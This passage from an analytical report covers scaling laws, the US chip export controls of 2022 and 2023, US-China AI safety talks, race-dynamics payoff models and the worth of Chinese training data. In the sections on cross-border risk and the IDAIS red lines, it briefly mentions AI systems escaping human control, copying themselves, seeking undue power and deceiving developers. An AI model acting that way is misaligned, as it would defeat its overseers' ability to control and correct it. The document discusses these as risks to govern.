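$$L = E + A\left(\frac{6D}{C}\right)^{\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

When $C$ is fixed, adding text lowers the last term but raises the middle one, because the model has to shrink. With a larger $C$, the middle term rises less, so each extra token helps more.

Compute and text are not equally valuable to trade, though. Suppose one country has ten times Chinchilla's compute but only 1.4 trillion tokens, while another has just Chinchilla's compute but unlimited text. On the published constants, the second country would gain about twice as much from matching the first's compute as the first would gain from the second's text. On the refitted constants, it would gain nearly seven times as much. Both countries could therefore gain from an exchange, but the country with the chips has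 less reason to want one.

### What the formula doesn't cover

$D$ counts only tokens of text, so it leaves out the purchases, loan records and camera footage that Lee had in mind. It also counts a page of spam the same as a page of a textbook. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that more data would help only if it was high-quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better data shifted the best balance towards larger models and fewer tokens. Good text may therefore make extra compute more useful, an effect that a token count doesn't measure.

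Specialised data can be scarce even when ordinary web text is plentiful. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives medical data, mathematical text, high-quality code and languages other than English as examples. It argues that data will be the real limit in the long run, because the amount of web text grows roughly linearly while the compute for training grows exponentially. It calls compute "effectively unbounded", on the grounds that developers can always add chips or train for longer. Adding chips is harder, however, for a developer whose suppliers need a licence to sell to it.

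The formula also assumes that a model is trained on each piece of text only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating text still helps, though each repetition adds less, and that adding computer code to the training data can help when text is limited. A developer with many chips but limited text can therefore do somewhat better than the worked example implies.

The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at each task and the developer needs suitable tasks, a way to grade the answers and a great deal of compute. It also omits the cost of running the finished model. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer that expects many users may train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (Olmo 3 had about 170).

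Still, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the main advice and found it robust. *Skaling* (2026) proposed a modified formula that usually predicts the loss more accurately. In one set of training runs, it cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two-thirds. A better formula could easily change the exact numbers in the worked example, but extra text would still do little for a small budget because processing text always takes compute.

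### The rules of October 2022

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and its American rival AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, followed with general rules on 7 October in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

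The stated purpose of the controls was to limit China's use of advanced chips for military modernisation and surveillance. The bureau said China was using them to speed up military planning, develop autonomous weapons systems and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and objected to AI surveillance tools "enabled by efficient processing of huge amounts of data". People who hoped for cooperation had argued that American chips and Chinese data would be more valuable together, but the bureau saw that as a reason to withhold the chips.

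An AI chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more. A chip could reach this with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

The bureau included the exchange of data because developers train large models on many chips at once. Each chip works on part of the problem and has to share its results with the others, so a fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting. The bureau would refuse most licence applications by default.

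American chip designers have most of their chips made in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only shipments from the United States would have missed those chips. The bureau therefore also claimed authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. It applied a similar rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist. They included the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu and the speech recognition company iFlytek. Lee had considered China especially strong in both fields. Another control covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer above a certain size.

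The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. It required licences for certain chipmaking machines and for any American goods going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defined advanced chips as processors with three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or beyond, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories would face a presumption of refusal, while the bureau would judge those for factories owned by multinationals case by case.

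Finally, the rules required "US persons", who include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping such a factory develop or produce advanced chips, even if they used no American goods. Help included shipping equipment, arranging its shipment and servicing it. Earlier controls had generally applied only to people who knew that their work contributed to a forbidden military use. The bureau argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military industry made such uses too hard to identify.

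### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, the A100, met both conditions. It could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had expected about $400 million in quarterly sales from the products at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

One month after the rules came out, Lee (2022) reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, that the company had found a way to keep selling to China. Its new A800 chip exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, so it did not meet the first condition for restriction. According to Disruptive.Asia, Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

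Nvidia then did the same with its next, much faster chip, the H100. According to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, the Chinese version, the H800, had about half the H100's transfer rate. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were soon using it, and DeepSeek later trained its best-known early models on it.

Slower connections lengthen training, but the effect depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging data. If they spend 80% of a training run calculating and 20% exchanging data, halving the connection speed doubles the time spent on exchange, and the run takes 20% longer. A buyer of H800s might therefore lose about a sixth of its training speed, and engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data. The bureau had meant to deny such buyers chips of this class altogether.

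### The revision of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new rules, which took effect a month later. The main one, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old test with measures of a chip's own performance, whatever the speed of its connections. One measure, "total processing performance", is essentially the old score of operations multiplied by bits. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The A800, which calculated as fast as the A100, was just above the limit, and the H800 was far above it.

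To stop companies from getting around the limit by combining many small but efficient chips, the bureau also added "performance density", roughly the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring only 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. An intermediate group included chips with the same score and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Exporters could ship these if they notified the government and it didn't object. Chips that scored below 4,800 and weren't designed or marketed for data centres were exempt, which spared most video game processors.

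The new rules also covered exports to many more countries, so that Chinese buyers couldn't order through a neighbouring country. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally approve sales to most of these countries, but not to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China. The bureau's companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chipmaking tools.

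One gap remained in the controls, because a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing any chips. The bureau said this worried it but had not yet decided what to do.

### The arguments at the time

When it revised the rules, the bureau also replied to 43 public comments on the 2022 version. Its main argument for the controls was that it couldn't keep chips away from China's military if they were sold freely to Chinese companies. One commenter expected China to face growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI by any workable route, as AI became more important and foreign chips improved further beyond those Chinese developers could get.

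The controls reflected a broader change in American policy. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". The scaling laws offered some support for using chips to keep that lead, since extra text wouldn't make up the difference if China's developers had much less compute. But the laws describe a fixed method of training, and a developer can also catch up by finding a better one.

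Some critics doubted that the controls would have much military effect, since most Chinese weapons use older chips that China can make itself. The bureau conceded this for some weapons, but said that China did need advanced chips for its most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to design weapons. This answer is reasonable, but the case for denying AI chips to every company in China is broader, and depends on how easily chips or models could pass from those companies to the military.

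Others worried about the cost to the United States. American companies funded research with money from Chinese sales, and could lose those sales to foreign competitors if other countries didn't adopt similar controls. This was a serious weakness in October 2022, because the United States acted alone and Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the most important chipmaking machines. It became less serious in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls.

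The Chinese government objected that Washington was abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its own technological dominance. In December 2022 it brought a case at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organisation was not the place to settle national security questions. The bureau insisted that its aim was security, not protecting American companies from competition, and Nvidia did lose sales because of the controls. But whatever the motive, keeping the largest possible lead in a technology with so many civilian uses will also hold back China's civilian economy. Some commenters had predicted that China would retaliate, and in July 2023 it announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making electronics.

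One commenter asked the government to strengthen ties with China instead, to reduce the risk of war and share the benefits of innovation. The bureau answered that the two governments were working together in other areas, but that it would still act where Chinese policy threatened American security.

The warning with the most lasting consequences was that the controls would help China's own chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips, because Nvidia's were better and came with software their engineers already knew. Once they couldn't buy the best American chips, they had to consider domestic suppliers, which would gain money and experience from any sales. One commenter reported that the rules had already given a "significant boost" to Chinese companies that make materials for chip factories.

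The bureau acknowledged the risk. It said that it had targeted items that China needed but didn't make, and that it would adjust the controls if this changed. The limits on chipmaking tools were meant to keep Chinese suppliers from meeting the new demand for their chips. The policy's success therefore depended on whether, and how quickly, Chinese factories could learn to make advanced chips without those tools. Another critic of the controls expected the factories to succeed, though slowly and at great cost.

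## 2023 and 2024: the case for safety cooperation and the first official talks

In November 2023, a month after the US government tightened its controls on chips, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The case for such talks depends on whether AI developed or used in one country could do serious harm in the other, and on whether the two countries can reduce that danger while competing.

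### Risks that cross borders

One fear is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and they can't stop it. Software can spread to computers anywhere, so a country that tests its own models carefully could still suffer if a careless laboratory abroad lost control of one. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, warned in 2026 that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China. No such disaster had happened by 2024, so people had to judge the size of the danger without examples.

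Terrorists or criminals might also use AI to design a disease or break into computer networks. Patricia Kim writes in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium and complex infrastructure, whereas AI is much easier to get and harder to monitor. A government can make its own companies block dangerous requests, but an attacker can use a foreign model instead. MacCarthy and Schonander note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that an attacker can download an open-weight model and modify it without the developer's knowledge. Each country's safety therefore depends partly on the least careful developer whose models are good enough to help an attacker.

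Each country's military AI is a danger to the other. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Donald Trump's first term, describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other feel less secure and respond in kind. If both sides let weapons act with little human involvement, a clash in the South China Sea could escalate before anyone had time to stop it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that one side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A country that keeps officers in charge of its own weapons still faces this risk, and it may feel pressure to automate because human decisions take time.

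The two governments' interests are closest on misuse by third parties, since neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. On military AI, a precaution that makes an accident less likely may also put the cautious side at a disadvantage in a war.

### Racing or taking care

As in the earlier example of safety checks, a country can lose by being careful even when both countries would gain if both were careful. Suppose each government can either race or be careful, which slows its AI development. The table lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

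| | China takes care | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is 1 higher if it races, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both took care.

Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that costs each country 10. The expected loss is $10p$, and the payoffs become:

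| | China takes care | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US takes care** | 3, 3 | $1-10p,\ 4-10p$ |
| **US races** | $4-10p,\ 1-10p$ | $2-10p,\ 2-10p$ |

If China takes care, the United States does better by taking care too as long as $3 > 4-10p$, which means $p > 0.1$. Above that level, mutual care is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. But if China races, the United States faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does. It gets $2-10p$ by racing and $1-10p$ by taking care, so it does better by racing. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, however large $p$ is. At $p = 0.5$, each country would expect $-3$ from mutual racing and 3 from mutual care, and they could still end up racing.

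This is an assurance problem: each country would be willing to take care if it were confident that the other would. To see how confident, let $q$ be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will take care. By taking care itself, the United States gains $10p-1$ if China does too, and loses 1 if China races. Care is therefore worthwhile when

$$q(10p-1) > 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad pq > 0.1.$$

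The United States needs to be more than 50% confident in China if $p$ is 0.2, but 20% is enough if $p$ is 0.5. A government that is very afraid of a catastrophe therefore needs less trust, but it always needs some, and a way to check the other side's behaviour would help provide it.

The belief that the other side is racing can be enough to keep a race going. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this belief as one of four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the table, this assumption determines the result once $p$ is above 0.1.

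The result also depends on the assumption that one racing country is as dangerous as two. If each racing country instead adds its own $p$, the United States gets $2-20p$ by racing and $1-10p$ by taking care when China races. Above $p = 0.1$ it should therefore take care whatever China does, and the assurance problem disappears. The more realistic version depends on the type of danger. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk, whereas two laboratories that each might lose control of an AI create roughly twice the risk of one.

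More elaborate models also lead to different conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if winning brings a large enough advantage, rivals race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be.

### How a lead affects safety

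In these tables a country either races or takes care, but in practice it can cut its precautions by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much competing teams would cut theirs. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

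A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI succeeds. The number $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With $\mu = 1.5$, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
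|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e=1$ | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, $e=1$ | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does too. The danger also falls as $\mu$ rises, because capability then counts for more and a team gains less by skipping precautions. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skip precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with building trust, so it could make the assurance problem harder to solve.

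When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the next team. This gives supporters of chip controls an argument, because a country with a longer lead can afford to be more careful. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, $s$ is 0.8 and the probability of disaster is 20%. But if the controls also raise enmity to 1, the probability rises to 60%, and the lead would have to double to bring it back to 20%.

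Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology or merging into joint projects could reduce enmity. But if the leader shares its technology and the two countries keep competing, its lead also shrinks, so the race could become more or less dangerous. Their formula also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release many models and learn from one another's.

### Different estimates of the danger

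These models assume that both sides estimate the danger equally. Suppose instead that, in the payoff table, Washington puts $p$ at 0.3 and Beijing puts it at 0.05. China then expects more from racing than from taking care, whether the United States takes care (3.5 against 3) or races (1.5 against 0.5), so it races. The United States foresees this and expects $-1$ from racing and $-2$ from taking care, so it races too. A low estimate of the danger by one government is therefore enough to start a race that the other badly wants to avoid.

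In principle, the worried country could offer the other something in return for being careful. Any concession worth more than 0.5 to China would make it prefer mutual care, and the United States would gain 4 from the change, before subtracting what it gave up. The same logic underlies "chips for safety", Singer's (2026) term in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* for a deal in which Washington would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. But such a deal gives a government a reason to seem less worried than it is. Washington would also need a way to verify that China was still being careful after receiving the chips.

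Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese leaders found talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract" and felt much less urgency than Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, doubted that the Chinese were really so uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks.

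Chinese officials had spoken publicly about the danger. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China's main standards body for AI later warned that systems might improve themselves faster than people could control. MIRI, a Californian research institute, wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs. A government gives up little by making speeches, so they are weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

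In Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts on the first Sino*, a Chinese specialist in technology law who attended several meetings of experts from both countries reports that the Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and the limits of American sanctions. Some also doubted American caution and thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to label AI-generated content and evaluate their models' safety, while the United States relied mainly on voluntary promises.

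### Bletchley and the scientists' statements

The first diplomatic step came at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. China joined the United States, the European Union and about 25 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on cooperation against the risks of the most advanced AI, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). That autumn China had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to be secure, controllable and fair, but neither document limited what any country could build.

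Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, researchers from China and the West held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Participants included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before training a system as well as before releasing it, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

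At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* first rules out systems that copy or improve themselves. Silicon UK lists the other red lines: seeking undue power, helping people make weapons of mass destruction, launching seriously harmful cyberattacks, and deceiving developers about whether a system might cross one of these lines. The list covers loss of control and misuse, but not the ordinary military uses of AI, where the two governments' interests conflict most.

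The scientists then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. One of the company heads was Kai-Fu Lee, who had predicted in 2018 that data would help China catch up and now ran his own AI company. The officials were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

At a third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, participants discussed how to enforce the red lines. They called AI safety a "global public good", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Economists use the term for something that benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so each country is tempted to let others pay. Ya-Qin Zhang, a participant and former president of Baidu, said that governments, including China's, had used the group's statements in making policy. His remark appears in the organisers'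 own *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, so it isn't independent evidence of the group's influence. The meetings do show that some of China's most respected computer scientists shared the fear of losing control of AI.

Former officials and business leaders held their own Track 2 dialogues, in which nobody speaks for a government. One group met in Thailand around the time of the official talks in Geneva, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Another met by video in August 2024. Its members included Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, according to the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (2024), which organised the Chinese side.

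### Geneva

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they expected an exchange of views and no concrete results, according to NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024). One official also ruled out technical collaboration and told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

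The White House published its account of the talks in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), and Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino* includes a translation of the Chinese government's account.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
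| Others present | Officials from the Commerce Department | Officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI", including by China | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| International rules | A "global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |

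Both accounts called the talks constructive, and the Chinese one added that both sides recognised AI's risks as well as its opportunities. Neither announced an agreement. The American statement didn't explain what "misuse" referred to, though *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) describes China's extensive use of AI in surveillance.

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a less friendly description, saying the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing also came hoping to gain insight and influence, and to look like a responsible power.

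### Why no second round followed

In August 2024 Sullivan went to Beijing to meet Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. The Chinese account says they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024)). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) says they discussed AI safety but doesn't mention a second round. Neither government announced a date, and no second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

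One problem was that the delegations came to Geneva to discuss different things. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. This slightly oversimplifies, since China also sent officials from its science ministry and internet regulator, but its choice of Yang as leader supports Singer's point. Geopolitechs notes that the foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles international negotiations on AI, and infers from Yang's appointment that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington.

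Chip controls were a harder problem than the choice of delegates. American officials saw the controls and the safety talks as separate matters. They would want to keep advanced chips from China's military even if AI never caused an accident, and precautions against a shared danger should be worth taking for their own sake. MacCarthy and Schonander make this case for later talks, arguing that each side should share its methods without asking for concessions in return.

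Under the payoff table, this position makes sense if Beijing already puts $p$ above 0.1. China would then need assurance about American behaviour, but not a payment. If Beijing's estimate is lower, assurance alone won't persuade it to take care, and talks can help only by changing its estimate. Either way, the chip controls could make assurance harder. Sullivan later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap".

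China replied that security couldn't be separated in this way. Wang told Sullivan that one country's security shouldn't rest on the insecurity of others, and urged Washington to stop suppressing Chinese science and technology. This objection has some force, because the United States was asking China to trust its intentions on AI while openly trying to stay as far ahead as possible. But lifting the controls wouldn't have made China's leaders any more worried about losing control of AI, and the United States had no agreed means of checking what they did with the chips.

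In Geneva, China wanted access to American technology, and the American side wanted a serious discussion of safety. Neither government's account of the talks mentions Chinese data as something to exchange. Any bargain would have been quite different from the chips-for-data trade that advocates of complementary strengths had imagined.

### The nuclear statement

The two governments cooperated at the United Nations in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity in July, and each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

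Biden and Xi then met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that they agreed on the need to address AI's risks, improve its safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) includes the nuclear statement and a call for international cooperation on AI but not these other points, so the clearest common ground was very narrow.

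Even the nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than some descriptions of it suggest. It would allow AI to help detect an incoming attack, for example, as long as a person decided how to respond. A false warning from such a system could still lead a president to make a terrible mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

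The statement also didn't require either side to give anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it wasn't a formal agreement, and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Sullivan told reporters the same day that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He presented the statement as a basic principle the two countries could build on.

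The statement may still have provided some assurance. R. David Edelman, another contributor to Brookings' collection of essays, recalls that around 2020 serious defence officials in each country suspected the other of putting AI on or near the nuclear button. Such a suspicion could push a country to automate its own forces even if it would rather not. Edelman credits years of unofficial dialogue, held at times when the governments weren't discussing the subject, with preparing the way for the statement.

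The dispute over chips continued in Lima. Xi criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a limited set of technologies, and named China's right to development as one of four red lines that Washington must not challenge. Sullivan defended the controls as a way to stop China from using advanced chips against the United States and its allies, and hoped the next administration would keep them. He also urged Trump's team to continue the AI dialogue, but found the team uninterested. The two governments did not agree to resume official talks on AI until May 2026.

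## 2023 to 2026: what Chinese data has been worth

By the time of the Geneva talks, Chinese data looked less valuable than Lee had expected. Language models learn mainly from public text rather than user records, and much more of that text is in English than in Chinese. As good text became scarcer, developers used chips to generate more. China may still have an advantage in data from factories, robots and other parts of the physical world, but its government restricts the export of the most valuable data.

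### Chinese text on the web

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese depend heavily on which pages are counted. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured a monthly archive from Common Crawl, the source of most of Olmo 3's text. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, by OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, gives estimates for the whole web and for the million most visited sites.

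| Pages included | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly Common Crawl archive | 45% | 5% |
| Whole web | 20% | 19% |
| Million most visited sites | 22% | 3% |

If the estimate for the whole web is right, it has nearly as much Chinese text as English, but crawlers collect little of the Chinese text. Outside crawlers can't reach many Chinese sites or read the large amount of writing inside apps such as WeChat. Pages also disappear. The official count of websites in China fell from 5.3 million in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023.

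The collections that developers train on are also mostly English. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a European collection of 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, and English makes up 55% of it. In Hugging Face's FineWeb, the share is 78%. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers languages other than English, has about 544 billion words of Mandarin, second only to Russian. The Mandarin text takes up 2.42 terabytes, or about 0.8 trillion characters at the usual three bytes each. Even if every character were a separate token, that would be far less than the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its largest V4 model.

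Much of the Chinese text that crawlers collect is rubbish. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1% of the Chinese text in Common Crawl's February archive for each year from 2021 to 2026. They used a program to pick out frequently repeated strings of characters, and a language model with web search to sort them into categories. In 2026, phrases from pornography, gambling, gaming and video sites, together with meaningless fragments, made up 79.5% of the text in strings of three or more characters, up from 38% a year earlier. Because the count leaves out shorter words and spam sites repeat the same phrases many times, this is not the share of Chinese pages that are spam. There is no comparable figure for English.

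Filtering removes most of this material. In five more carefully selected Chinese collections, the share was below 1%. But filtering leaves less text, and foreign developers may do it badly. In 2024, researchers found that many of the longest Chinese entries in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o were phrases associated with spam, pornography and gambling.

Chinese developers have made up for the shortage partly by training on English. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024) describes a Chinese model trained on about twice as much English as Chinese, because the English web pages were of higher quality. But Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that most Chinese models are trained on data that is more than 60% Chinese, according to TechNode (2025). This may be true of small models built for particular industries. However, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens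 would need about 20 trillion tokens of Chinese to reach 60%, or 25 times as much as FineWeb2 contains.

Censorship limits the supply further. Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, developers of public chatbots should reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, including political writing that the authorities consider subversive. But Chinese developers have less to fear from copyright law. ARI counted at least 47 copyright lawsuits over training data against American companies and about five against Chinese ones.

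### How long public text will last

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the world's usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. The true number could easily be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, the largest would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. They changed to a later date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages make good training material and that some repetition does little harm.

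DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of this stock. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer would want nine times as much text only if it had about 80 times as much compute. The developers with the most chips will therefore run short of text first. This is probably the best reason to think American companies could one day want Chinese data. But the public Chinese web wouldn't help them much, since the Mandarin in FineWeb2 is less than 0.3% of the stock.

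The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, considers the open web "largely exhausted" and argues that the remaining advantage lies in data from companies and the physical world.

### Making data with chips

Developers can also have models write new training data. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of maths problem on one attempt in ten. If it tries each problem 16 times, the chance of at least one correct answer is

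$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the correct solutions. The model then succeeds more often and can move on to harder problems. If the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 160 million tokens and solves about 815 of the problems. The developer needs the problems and a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

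Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, making the steps that led to them less likely. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained this way without first being shown human-written worked solutions. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so practice didn't completely replace human writing, but the improvement came from compute rather than more text.

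The method works best when answers are easy to check reliably. A computer can test a program in seconds, but someone may have to wait for a patient to recover or get worse to find out whether a diagnosis was right. A robot that practises picking up cups needs a real cup or a very good simulation of one.

### What distillation transfers

Chinese developers can also get machine-written data by distilling American models, which means training on those models' answers. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, described distillation as a common way to make training data and noted that American companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American developers also distil Chinese models, as the Allen Institute did with Alibaba's QwQ for Olmo 3.

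Training a Chinese model on a US model's answers can involve little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of a single expensive query.

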